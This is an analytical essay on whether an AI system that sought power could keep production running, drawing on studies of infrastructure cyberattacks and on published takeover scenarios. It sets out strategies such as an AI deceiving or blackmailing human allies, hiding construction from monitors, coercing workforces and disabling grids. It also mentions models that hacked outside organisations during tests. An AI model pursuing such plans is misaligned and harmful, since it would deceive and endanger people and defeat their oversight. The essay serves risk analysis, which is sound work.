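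He argues that Maschmeyer should count secrecy as a fourth variable, which attackers can give up for speed and scale. He cites a Chinese group that broke into more than 30,000 email servers with little concern about being noticed. He also thinks Maschmeyer pays too little attention to operations that reach many victims at once. The Russian intrusion through the software company SolarWinds gave the attackers access to 18,000 organisations, and they exploited more than a hundred of them. Because Maschmeyer assesses each operation separately, he could miss the cumulative effect of many small ones.

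These criticisms apply more strongly to disruption than to production. An intruder who gives up secrecy can do a lot of damage before the owners respond, but one who wants to produce something has to keep the factory running after they notice. Producing anything for years would require close control of many plants at once, the combination Maschmeyer finds hardest to achieve.

The trade-offs arise because the intruder has to hide from an owner who can throw it out. If an AI system had already taken over and nobody could remove it, it would no longer need secrecy and could take as long as it liked to learn how each plant worked. The trilemma is therefore a much smaller obstacle to using machinery after a takeover than to seizing it, although the AI would still lack the missing electrodes and spare parts.

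### AI and the cost of preparation

AI may already be reducing the preparation that slowed the Ukrainian operations. In August 2026 the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, relayed a warning from government agencies about activity against industrial controllers. It noted that AI can reduce the time and expertise needed to create tools for such attacks. The activity was mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

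Maschmeyer expected AI to give attackers more control over large operations, but also to help defenders detect them. Healey replied that new technologies have often favoured attackers, and that only a handful of organisations can afford the best defences. Lohn (2025) compared arguments on both sides in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, found no single answer, and called his assessments preliminary. If AI shortens the 14 months of study to a few days, blackouts like the one in 2015 will become easier to cause. Whether they would last longer depends on how quickly crews can restore power by hand.

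### Motive or limit

The main weakness of this record is that none of the intruders seems to have wanted to make anything, so it is weak evidence about what they could have done with the machines. CERT Polska says the attacks of December 2025 had a "purely destructive objective" and compares them to arson. The purpose of the British attack is unclear, though The Telegraph suggested it might have been a show of capability. Lohn's survey of attackers includes criminals who want money, terrorists who want disruption, activists with a cause and people who break in for entertainment. The aims of states vary, but a state that wants more steel can build its own steelworks.

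Criminals are a partial exception, because they will take money from almost any source. They hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency, but there is no well-known case of criminals secretly running a factory for its output, even though factories make valuable goods. The need to collect and sell the goods may stop them. But ransom may pay better for less trouble, so their behaviour is only weak evidence for a physical limit.

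Motive also affects the evidence on disruption. Healey suspects that cyberattacks look weak partly because governments have held back, and that governments may take greater risks in a more dangerous period. If he is right, the short outages in the table understate what a determined attacker could do. The evidence about limits is still better for disruption than for production, because there are no known attempts at production, while some attackers clearly tried to cause more disruption and failed. The Polish attackers wanted to cut off people's heating, and the 2016 attackers in Ukraine had a tool that could have damaged equipment.

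The argument that hijacked machines cannot sustain production therefore has to rest mainly on how plants work. Factory owners' experience is better evidence of this than intruders' attacks, because owners want to run production remotely and have every right to the machines. They have spent decades and large sums trying to run plants with fewer workers, and even BMW's Munich body shop still has employees on the machinery.

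## The reply that disruption is enough to take power

The recorded intrusions stopped machines for hours or days and produced nothing. One reply is that this doesn't offer much protection, because an AI system seeking power may not need to make anything at first. It needs to disable the people who could resist, and it can rebuild slowly afterwards.

### Disable first, rebuild later

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper mainly about how states should treat AI as a matter of national security, sketches a takeover of this kind in one paragraph. In this scenario, a capable AI system gains a physical foothold by hacking the humanoid robots that several companies are developing for warehouses, factories and homes. It uses the robots in a biological attack that leaves people unable to respond. It can then take much longer than a human life to rebuild infrastructure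 under its sole control.

This scenario is persuasive because the AI system removes its opponents first, so it can then fail at a step and try again. A step that works on one attempt in twenty has a 99.4 per cent chance of working at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Repetition overcomes bad luck and can make up for a lack of knowledge, but it doesn't help with a step that the system has no means of performing.

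The scenario also addresses Gartzke's point that an artillery barrage needs infantry to follow it, because the robots serve as the infantry. Hendrycks and colleagues call present humanoid robots rudimentary, so the scenario relies on future models. They say other plans could be faster and need fewer robots, but they do not work those plans out, and they give the rebuilding only a few words.

Most past outages were too short to disable a society. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an attack could destroy grid transformers, which can take years to replace. An attacker could also prolong an outage by continuing to attack. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) compares rogue software with a rogue weapon such as an armed drone. A drone soon needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so the paper likens losing control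 of one to an industrial accident. Software agents can copy themselves and keep attacking without any of these.

Dubber and Lazar think that such agents could damage infrastructure on a catastrophic scale without being superintelligent. They found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous one, and they considered independent decision-making during an operation the weakest link. AI systems have since shown more independence. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had hacked into outside organisations during tests, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026). Breaking into computers is still much less than disabling a country's power stations.

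Software agents also depend on logistics, since an agent that brought down the grid would shut down many of its own copies. The contrast with the drone holds for an attack that lasts days but weakens over months. Dubber and Lazar also recommend that utilities keep analogue backups, like the manual control that kept the water running in South St. Paul.

### Three goals

"Taking power" can mean several things that require very different amounts of production. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* distinguishes human extinction from a social breakdown caused by attacks on power grids or finance, and from a future in which people survive but have ceded control to machines. The corresponding goals for an AI system are to replace people, to paralyse a society, and to rule over living people.

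| Goal | What has to keep working | For how long | Who does the physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralyse | The computers that run the AI system | Days to months | Nobody, until repairs begin |
| Rule over living people | Those computers, and enough of the economy to support the population | Indefinitely | Mostly people |
| Replace people | Power, chips, machines and every industry that supplies them | Indefinitely | Machines only |

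Paralysis is the easiest of the three to achieve, but it is not a takeover by itself. An AI system could cause it even if the attack also destroyed the AI system itself.

Some recent warnings concern the abilities best suited to this goal. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Control of the internet would give an AI system many computers and a way to interfere with much else, but it would not add any machines that can do manual work. The Korea Times mentions his warning alongside the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low for a loss of control.

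According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI systems would have to get much better at planning independently over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. These are abilities for seizing power, and none involves making anything. An AI system that wanted to keep power without people would also need to be able to make things.

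Anyone who wants to rule living people has to limit the damage they do. A blackout that forces a government to submit also stops the factories and farms that the new ruler would need, so the threat of a blackout is more useful to the ruler than the blackout itself. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how similar power could be gained without an attack. Companies and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because their competitors do, until switching the systems off would destroy people's livelihoods. AI systems that gained control this way would inherit a working economy. Whether people would keep working for a ruler they had not chosen, for pay or under threat, is a separate question.

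### Killing the workforce

Replacing people is the most demanding goal, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI system that attempted it suddenly would probably doom itself. AI Impacts was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI system would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict, so the AI system might not win even if people lost in this way.

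Data centres need electricity from power plants that people run, delivered over a grid with many parts that break and need replacements from factories. The chips wear out too. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the type of processor that runs most advanced AI, lasts about five to seven years. The supply chain for new ones is among the most complicated in the world, with only a few key companies at each step, spread across several countries. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, passed on through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

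AI Impacts considers four objections:

- **The AI system could work out how to do everything itself.** AI Impacts accepts that it might, but says that it could not be confident without testing its skills in practice. Robots with hands as good as a person's would greatly reduce the risk without removing it, since most people have such hands and still have to learn a trade.
- **It could do the tests first.** It could, but people would notice an AI system making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice that it was deceiving them about its aims.
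- **It could enslave or persuade the people who have the skills.** It would need cooperation from all the relevant people around the world, which AI Impacts thinks is much harder than winning over a small, selected group.
- **It might not care about its own survival.** A system with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, while a system without such goals has less reason to seek power. AI Impacts grants that some people kill others and themselves, and that an AI system might do the same.

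The answer about testing seems weaker than it first appears, because the tests need not be secret. Manufacturers would like AI systems to run their factories, and utilities would like help with their grids. A system that learned these jobs at its owner's request would be testing its skills, but it would look like a good product. AI Impacts calls it obviously dangerous to ask an AI system to show that it can recreate itself, but a request to raise output at a chip plant would not sound dangerous.

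"All of the relevant people" also overstates how many people are needed, because many stages have interchangeable plants. The system needs nearly everyone only at stages with one or two suppliers, though chip-making has such stages.

A commenter complains that the essay doesn't look for solutions from the AI system's side, and so misses partial ones. Chip lifetime is a good example. Chips last five to seven years, but that is a deadline only for a system that needs all its chips at once, since a system that needs fewer can keep the rest as spares. If the total stock is S chips, each runs for L years, and the system needs U at a time, the supply lasts S × L ÷ U years. The next table assumes a stock of 100 million chips, a round number chosen for illustration.

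| Chips in use at once | Supply if a chip lasts 6 years | Supply if a chip lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 6 years | 20 years |
| 50 million | 12 years | 40 years |
| 10 million | 60 years | 200 years |
| 1 million | 600 years | 2,000 years |

The longest of these times are unrealistic, since electronics also deteriorate in storage and a machine would have to fetch and install every spare. But the time available depends more on how much computing the system needs than on whether a chip lasts six years or twenty. Today's leading AI models run on many linked chips, but a future system that matched a person's abilities on one chip could keep running on existing stocks for a very long time.

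The premise about electricity is harder to avoid, because a system can keep spare chips for years but cannot store years' worth of electricity, and a grid needs constant attention.

### Two robots and a solar panel

A thought experiment from online debates about AI risk supposes that all humans die at once and one AI system survives without the power grid. The system is about as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, and it runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots search houses and data centres for more chips and panels, and each chip they connect to a panel runs another copy of the system. They also build more robots from scrap to help with the work.

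The proposer of the scenario asked what would break within weeks or months. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and chips may last for decades if the robots keep them cool and free of dust. Robots can also repair one another. Students have already built cheap, remotely operated robots that can vacuum a floor or cook a meal. The growing group of copies would need a long time to learn to make chips, but it would have that time. It could also use simple, slow methods that no company would pay for, because existing supply chains are designed for low cost rather than simplicity.

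A sceptic replied that power generation would fail within weeks, two at most by one estimate, and that every building project would then stop. The only support for the two-week estimate was forum posts, though a grid without staff probably would fail quickly. The proposer pointed out that the system had its own panel so that it would not need the grid. The sceptic had missed that detail, and conceded that such a system could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully.

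This substantial concession grants that a supply chain doesn't need people in principle, provided that something else supplies the manual labour, power and time. The original argument never claimed otherwise, but the concession rules out treating human labour as a permanent safeguard.

The concession leaves open how long the rebuilding would take. The sceptic had earlier guessed that if AI systems took over before automating the economy, they would need 300 to 3,000 years or more before they could keep producing robots, but gave no calculation for that range. The sceptic's broader point was that even a delay of a year or more before AI systems could do without people would matter, because people could use that time to detect and contain a hostile system.

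The concession also doesn't show that the robots are good enough. Even the first job takes manual skill, because many home solar installations switch off when the grid fails and somebody has to rewire them. A resourceful electrical engineer could do this with common parts, but whether a robot could depends on its dexterity.

Another participant suspected that robots built from scrap would be less reliable and less precise than the ones that built them. This could eventually make their numbers fall. If each robot builds two more before it wears out, two robots have 256 descendants in the seventh generation. If the number each robot builds drops by 10 per cent with each generation, the seventh has only about 28, and later generations are smaller still. The robots might avoid this decline by salvaging precise factory-made parts or learning to use real machine tools. But the scenario depends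 on each generation building about as well as the last, and nobody has shown that robots made from scrap could do that.

The thought experiment also assumes that nobody is left to interfere. If some people survived, a few of them with hammers could easily stop two robots collecting panels from rooftops. A system with thousands of robots in many places would be harder to stop, but it would first have to get through the stage when it had only a few. The scenario therefore depends on how many people survive the initial attack.

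### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND Corporation, examines whether an AI system could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. They set aside whether an AI system would try to cause extinction, and they counted only the death of the entire species.

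The report examined nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate warming of the climate. Vermeer writes that even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive. The report concluded that AI could not cause nuclear weapons to be used "at present", because command systems have strict safeguards. According to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), this could change if governments put AI into the chain of decisions or if AI gained unauthorised access.

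The team could not rule out extinction from a pandemic, but could not determine whether it was likely. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI system would therefore have to reach isolated communities after society had collapsed. By then the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

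In the report, the team called only the climate scenario a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of its hypothesis. The scenario involves releasing a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. That is less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year. The team was unsure what part AI would play, but the AI system would have to hide the purpose of the work from international monitors.

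Control of existing machines was not enough to cause extinction in any of the three scenarios, though three are too few to establish a rule. Nuclear war would use existing weapons but falls short of extinction. The climate scenario could kill everyone, but it needs chemical manufacturing on an enormous scale before it can do any harm.

The report found that an AI system would need four capabilities to cause extinction:

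- the objective of causing it
- control of the key physical systems, such as the means to launch weapons or make chemicals
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

Vermeer says that the attempt would fail if any of these four capabilities were missing. He concludes that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, though not completely impossible. He also thinks that somebody could plausibly build an AI system with all four, perhaps by accident. The report adds that extinction is not plausible in the three scenarios unless some actor deliberately seeks it, and that even such an actor would face significant constraints.

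The fourth capability links RAND's study to the AI Impacts essay, which argues that a system that killed everyone would not last long without them. RAND's pandemic scenario suggests that a system that still depended on people to keep running would be unable to kill everyone who survived the pandemic. The scavenging robots would have to avoid these survivors.

Vermeer repeated his doubts in September 2026, when two researchers who had worked at Anthropic warned publicly that AI might kill everyone. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he called forecasts of extinction "prophecies" that rest on critical assumptions nobody can test. Some reassurances also rest on such assumptions. Critics of the RAND report object that its researchers chose three methods of killing, and that a system far more intelligent than they are could use others. RAND's findings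 are good evidence about the scenarios it examined but much weaker evidence about others.

### Control without extinction

The critics' more important objection is that RAND tested the wrong goal, because someone who seizes power seldom kills everyone in the territory. The critics cite the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. It killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. By this reasoning, an AI system only has to show its strength and disable enough of its opponents to take power. If it later wanted people to die out, it could use any method and take as long as it wished.

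The critics are right that ruling people takes far less killing than wiping them out. But in their example, Germany had more than bombers. Its troops had invaded four days before the bombing and were already in the city, and more could follow. Its weapons factories at home did not depend on the Netherlands. Dutch commanders also knew who was attacking them and had someone to surrender to. An AI system that could cause blackouts but had no robots or human followers would have no equivalent of the German troops.

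An AI system in control could take its time pursuing its goals, but it would have to maintain its equipment from the start. Backup generators, for example, run out of fuel within days unless someone refills them. The system could rebuild gradually, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe, only if it could keep its own computers running in the meantime. It could do that with enough capable robots, an independent source of power and a store of spare parts. It would have to acquire most of these before the attack, while people could still notice.

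The system could also leave the power stations running and their staff alive. It could then take as long as it needed, provided the staff kept coming to work.

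## The reply that people would do the building

Factories already make the new chips and spare parts an AI system would need, and their workers know how to make them. According to this reply, the system would not have to operate the factories itself because people would do the building for it, some for pay and others because it had persuaded, deceived or threatened them. Those who make this reply accept that commands alone build very little, but they deny that this gives people much protection.

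### Karnofsky's "AI headquarters"

Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a version of this reply in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines AI systems that can do whatever a person can do from a computer and that, for some reason, cooperate to overthrow humanity. Their advantage could come from numbers, so he does not assume that they are much cleverer than people. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

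The copies could earn money by trading or developing new technology, but people could still switch off their servers. Karnofsky therefore expects the copies to seek an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they can safely run servers and factories. Human allies would rent or buy it. The AI systems might win these allies through deception, blackmail, or a sincere promise to treat them better once the AI systems were in charge. Since the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might not notice anything unusual. Other people could make robots for the AI systems without knowing that the systems had a hidden way to control the robots.

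Karnofsky calls the details speculative and does not estimate how quickly a headquarters could acquire factories. Still, the plan needs fewer conspirators than it may seem to, because most of the people whose cooperation AI Impacts thought so hard to win already work for any customer who pays. An ally who rents the property may have to keep a secret, but a steelworker who fills an order does not know or care who will use the steel.

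Money buys work only while banks, shops and transport function, so a system that relies on paying people cannot also black out the countries where its suppliers operate. The sums are also large, as the €1 billion for BMW's battery factory suggests. A customer who placed orders on that scale at every stage of chip-making would be hard to overlook, even if every order looked innocent.

### Building with a government's help

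An AI system that controlled a government could build openly, at least within that country. Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, describes such a path in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He assumes a world in which AI never becomes vastly more intelligent than people and nobody can build microscopic self-copying robots. His scenario has three steps:

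1. An AI system takes power in one country by manipulating people and cooperating with them, for example as the secret adviser of a politician who wins an election.
2. It builds a large robotic infrastructure there, with robots making more robots.
3. It attacks other countries with weapons that kill most of the people in them.

Hendrycks and colleagues put the attack before the rebuilding, but Turchin puts construction first because an AI system needs a constant supply of electricity and remains vulnerable to people until it can replace them. He admits that the second step is the most dangerous for the AI system, since other countries could see the construction and bomb it. He expects the system to rule through human puppets and build underground.

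Turchin thinks the second step might take about a year and that chip factories would be the main difficulty. He also says the infrastructure would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. A year seems far too short for that. BMW took 18 months to reorganise a third of one factory site, with experienced suppliers and no need to hide anything. Because the chip supply chain spans several countries, the system would also have to keep importing equipment and materials, and exporters could stop selling if they became suspicious.

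*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, depends less on secrecy. In it, the competing governments of the United States and China let AI systems direct a rapid industrial build-up in special economic zones, and car factories switch to making robots. In the version that ends in disaster, the AI systems turn on people only after the robot economy can run without humans.

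Everyone in this scenario can see the robots, but people misjudge the aims of the systems that design them. Inspectors looking for suspicious purchases would find nothing, because the government has approved the purchases. But people own the factories and staff many of them during the build-up, so they could stop it if they learned the systems' real aims in time. The scenario's pace is a forecast that depends on robots good enough to take over from the people who build them.

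Turchin notes that an AI system content to rule living people would need no robots, because it could enslave them.

### Work for pay

AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, have begun to pay people for physical work, though on a very small scale. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets software post tasks, choose workers and pay them. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes some early offers. One was $100 for holding up a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign" in a crowded place, and another was for collecting a package from a post office. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick.

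Two studies have since measured what the site offers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 were posted through software connections rather than the ordinary web pages. That does not prove an AI agent acted alone, since a person can use such a connection or give the agent its orders. One of the 99 was for an urgent delivery and came from an account that appeared to be an AI agent. The site labelled all 99 posters as human, so workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them.

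YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 tasks from a 31 May snapshot, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Of these, 48.5 per cent required action in the physical world. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and those 72 came from 20 account names. YeckehZaare points out that such labels cannot show who designed or supervised a task.

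Both studies count advertisements for work, and much less work may have been done. By May, requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks. In February, 37 listings were marked "completed", but 35 of those showed no worker in any of the open slots. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 review of AI agents, warns against generalizing from the February figures until researchers have repeated the measurement on other platforms and over time.

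Workers were plentiful. The February listings drew 50,953 applications, a median of 29 per listing, for tasks that paid a median of $25 per worker. RentAHuman now claims more than 787,000 profiles, although someone who creates a profile may not turn up for work. Checking the work may be harder than finding someone to do it. In May, 37 per cent of the tasks required a photograph as proof, because a distant employer cannot otherwise see whether anyone did the job.

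Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is better evidence because an AI agent has directed people there for months. The startup Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave the agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, hired painters, a furniture contractor and gig workers to fit out the shop, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*, and then hired two employees to run it. It manages the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

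The founders told Good Morning America that they watched the hiring without intervening. Luna advertised the jobs, invited 20 candidates to phone interviews, and sometimes offered a job after about three minutes. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI agent recruited a barista in much the same way at a café that Andon Labs also set up.

People were much more involved when Luna dismissed an employee in August 2026 for arriving late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) explains that Andon Labs told Luna to look the policy up, reviewed its recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Luna at first recommended only a formal warning. It changed its advice after a staff member asked what Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, admitted was "a leading question". The Indian Express'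 *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026) relays that detail from Time's account of the shop's records.

The shop has not made a profit. Its $100,000 had fallen to $61,186 after five months, and Petersson said Luna's management and business decisions had contributed to the losses. If the rent came out of that money, it would account for nearly all of the fall, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Luna trades. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop other than marketing the startup.

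These cases make it hard to argue that people would refuse to take orders from software. They are much weaker evidence that software could organise production. A shop sells goods that other companies have already made, and Luna depended on Andon Labs to sign the lease and employ the staff. The workers also knew that a human company guaranteed their wages. They might not have agreed to work for an AI system that they knew was trying to seize power.

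### Guiding people who lack the skills

If an AI system could tell unskilled people what to do at every step, it could hire almost anyone. Forethought, a research group, treats AI-directed human labour as a distinct phase of industrial growth. How well such guidance works has to be tested, and laboratory work is a demanding test because so much of it depends on manual skill.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All could use the internet. The researchers also gave 77 participants the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off, and blocked AI models for the other 76. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no human guidance on the tasks. Assessors judged the results without knowing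 each participant's group.

The main test was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI help (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did so. Chance could easily explain the difference. AI help also made no statistically significant difference to any single task in the full group, although its users did somewhat better on four of the five.

Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate handicap as well as a large benefit. People with AI help also got further through the intermediate steps, even when they did not finish.

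The models could produce clear instructions, but some of their advice was wrong. On one task they often recommended unsuitable materials, and participants who used them ordered the right materials about as often as those who didn't. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them increasingly thought the models would have helped.

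This is fairly strong evidence that a chatbot of mid-2025 could not turn a novice into a competent technician in two months. It does not settle what models from 2026 can do, since they may make fewer mistakes. The trial could also easily have missed a moderate benefit, because few people finished even with ordinary internet access. Participants also had to think of the right questions to ask. A system that watched through a camera and corrected each movement as it happened might do better, but the trial didn't test one.

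An AI employer would have little reason to hire novices if it could afford experienced workers. Guidance matters most when skilled people are scarce or refuse to help. Even a much larger improvement might not be enough for a factory, which needs people to do a task properly hundreds of times a day rather than once in eight weeks.

### The power to hurt

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by force from making someone hand it over. A strong enough army can seize a hill whatever the defenders want. The power to hurt gets results only by influencing what the victim chooses to do, and it is most successful when the threatener does not have to use it. For a threat to work, the victim has to know what the threatener wants, believe the threat, and expect that giving in will prevent the harm.

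A robot could take a crate of chips from a warehouse by force, but most labour, especially skilled work, requires the worker's cooperation. An AI system without enough robots of its own would have to bargain with people to get them to build for it, and its control of machines would help only by giving it something to bargain with.

States have had little success at this kind of bargaining through computers. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Valeriano and Jensen (2019) examined 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, using a dataset they maintain with Ryan Maness. Only 11 (4 per cent) appear to have won even a temporary political concession, and in all 11 the attacker also used other means, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats. This agrees with Gartzke's doubts about coercion and rests on many more cases than he had.

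The 4 per cent figure needs some care because 148 of the operations were espionage, and spies usually want information rather than concessions. If all 11 successes came from the other 124 operations, the rate would be about 9 per cent. Many of those 124 were probably harassment with no definite demand. The figure therefore measures how often cyber operations led to concessions, and a clear and serious threat might succeed more often. The data also end in 2016 and cover governments, which can retaliate and have more to lose than companies do by appearing weak.

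Companies give in more often. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs for their victims, reported that about 23 per cent of its cases ended in payment in the third quarter of 2025, down from about 85 per cent in early 2019. Victims who hire a negotiator may not be typical, but the decline suggests that organisations become harder to extort as they gain experience and keep better backups.

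Even the high figure from 2019 would be weak evidence about years of forced production. A ransom victim pays once and hopes the trouble will then end. Forced workers face the same demand every day with no end date, so they gain much less by giving in. They also have time to look for a way out.

Suppose that a plant's workforce, if it has obeyed so far, has a fixed chance of obeying for another month. If that chance is 90 per cent, the workforce has about a 0.2 per cent chance of going five years without refusing. At 99 per cent a month the five-year chance is 55 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is 94 per cent. If production needs 20 such plants, and each workforce obeys or refuses independently of the others, even 99.9 per cent a month gives only a 30 per cent chance that none of them refuses in five years.

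This calculation underestimates the threatener's chances, because a refusal need not be final. The threatener can punish it and restart the plant, and workers may get used to obeying. But the calculation also leaves out resistance short of refusal. Workers can go slowly, report what is happening, or introduce small faults that look like honest mistakes, and in a long production chain one such fault may be enough to make the whole effort fail.

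Punishing people would also hurt a system that depends on them. A blackout would stop the factories the system wanted to run, and killing the workers would deprive it of their skills. The workers know this, which makes the threat less believable. Where several plants make the same thing, the system would lose less by punishing one of them. It could destroy one of 20 to frighten the other 19, losing 5 per cent of output. This would not work at a stage of production with a single supplier.

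Threats against individuals avoid much of this problem. Revealing an executive's secret does not reduce production, and Karnofsky expects AI systems to threaten key people such as political leaders and company heads. A chief executive who gave in could keep thousands of employees at work without any of them hearing about the threat. But the secret is of no further use to the blackmailer once it is out, and the victim may confess first.

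Forced production can last. Slavery in the Americas continued for centuries, and German industry used millions of forced workers during the Second World War. In both cases the people in charge had overseers on site and a state to catch those who ran away. Cameras could do some of an overseer's watching, as they already do in Luna's shop, but they cannot stop someone from walking out. An AI system without robots would therefore have to pay or persuade a smaller group of people to guard the rest.

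### How many people it would take

The size of that workforce affects every version of this reply. Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed it in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine Asterisk. They disagree by decades about when AI systems could do without people entirely. Cotra suggested that before then, a small number of people might be able to sustain a large population of AI systems. She asked Lee to imagine a thousand people doing unskilled physical work, wearing cameras on their heads and taking directions from the AI through earpieces.

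Lee agreed that such a society would be possible in theory, a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost, if people were willing to take part. He hoped they would not be, and he thought it would need tens of millions of people rather than a thousand. Machines might do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone would have to be there to do the remaining 1 per cent. People would also have to climb telephone poles and lay cables through crawl spaces. These jobs are scattered around the world, so a small group living in one place could not do them all.

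Cotra replied that she was also imagining millions of robots, with people doing only the leftover tasks. Lee still did not think thousands would be enough. Later in the conversation he was less sure of the figure and said it might be millions, or tens or hundreds of millions.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about how far automation will have gone by then, but their views of the present are close. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee did not object. Neither had counted, and Cotra wants someone to map which jobs in the supply chain people still do and track how the number of people changes.

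She thinks the number matters for takeover because a small workforce would be much easier to obtain. She argues that once an AI system needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few coerced workers or willing defectors from the human side could be enough. The next table illustrates the difference with round numbers, assuming pay of $50,000 a year, one overseer for every 20 workers, and one worker in 1,000 each year who escapes or tells the authorities.

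| People needed | Pay per year | Overseers, if the work is forced | Workers who escape or talk each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50 million | 50 | 1 |
| 100,000 | $5 billion | 5,000 | 100 |
| 10 million | $500 billion | 500,000 | 10,000 |

A rich individual could pay the smallest of these workforces, and a cult or a criminal gang could supply it. The largest would cost as much as a big country's government spends and would be impossible to hide, so it could operate only if people did not understand what they were building or the AI system already ruled them.

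A small workforce has a drawback for the AI system, though, since each worker may be harder to replace, depending on what work is left for people. The system can hire a replacement for someone who only follows instructions through an earpiece. But an engineer who has spent ten years learning the faults of one machine in a Taiwanese chip factory could stop production by staying at home.

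## Whether flexible factories would close the gap

An AI system could depend less on such specialists if each of its machines could do more than one job. Flexible fabrication uses computer-controlled mills, 3D printers and similar machines, which work from files that can be sent over a network as easily as a stop command. If only the file had to change between products, whoever controlled the machines could switch from making pump parts to making robot joints. That would largely remove one premise of the argument against building, that most machines can do only a narrow range of tasks. It would leave open who supplies the metal and repairs the machines.

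### One bracket through a mill

A mill cuts metal away from a block with a spinning tool until only the part is left. In a computer-controlled mill, motors move the tool through a list of positions in a program, usually written in a language called G-code. An example is a steel bracket that holds a cooling pump in a data centre, made on a mill that moves its tool along three axes.

The bracket starts as a design file that describes its surfaces. A programmer chooses the cutters, their order and their speeds, and software calculates the toolpath, the line that the tip of the cutter follows. All of this is information, so a remote party can do it.

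The next steps are physical. A block of the right steel has to reach the machine, and a vice or fixture has to hold it firmly without covering the surfaces to be cut. In an ordinary workshop, a machinist does this by hand. At the German aircraft-engine maker MTU, a robot places each blank in a clamping device, fastens it with many screws and loads it into one of five machine tools (Weidemann 2022, *Automated airfoil production paves way to the smart factory*, in the company's own magazine). The clamps have to suit only one family of parts, the blade-shaped engine parts called airfoils.

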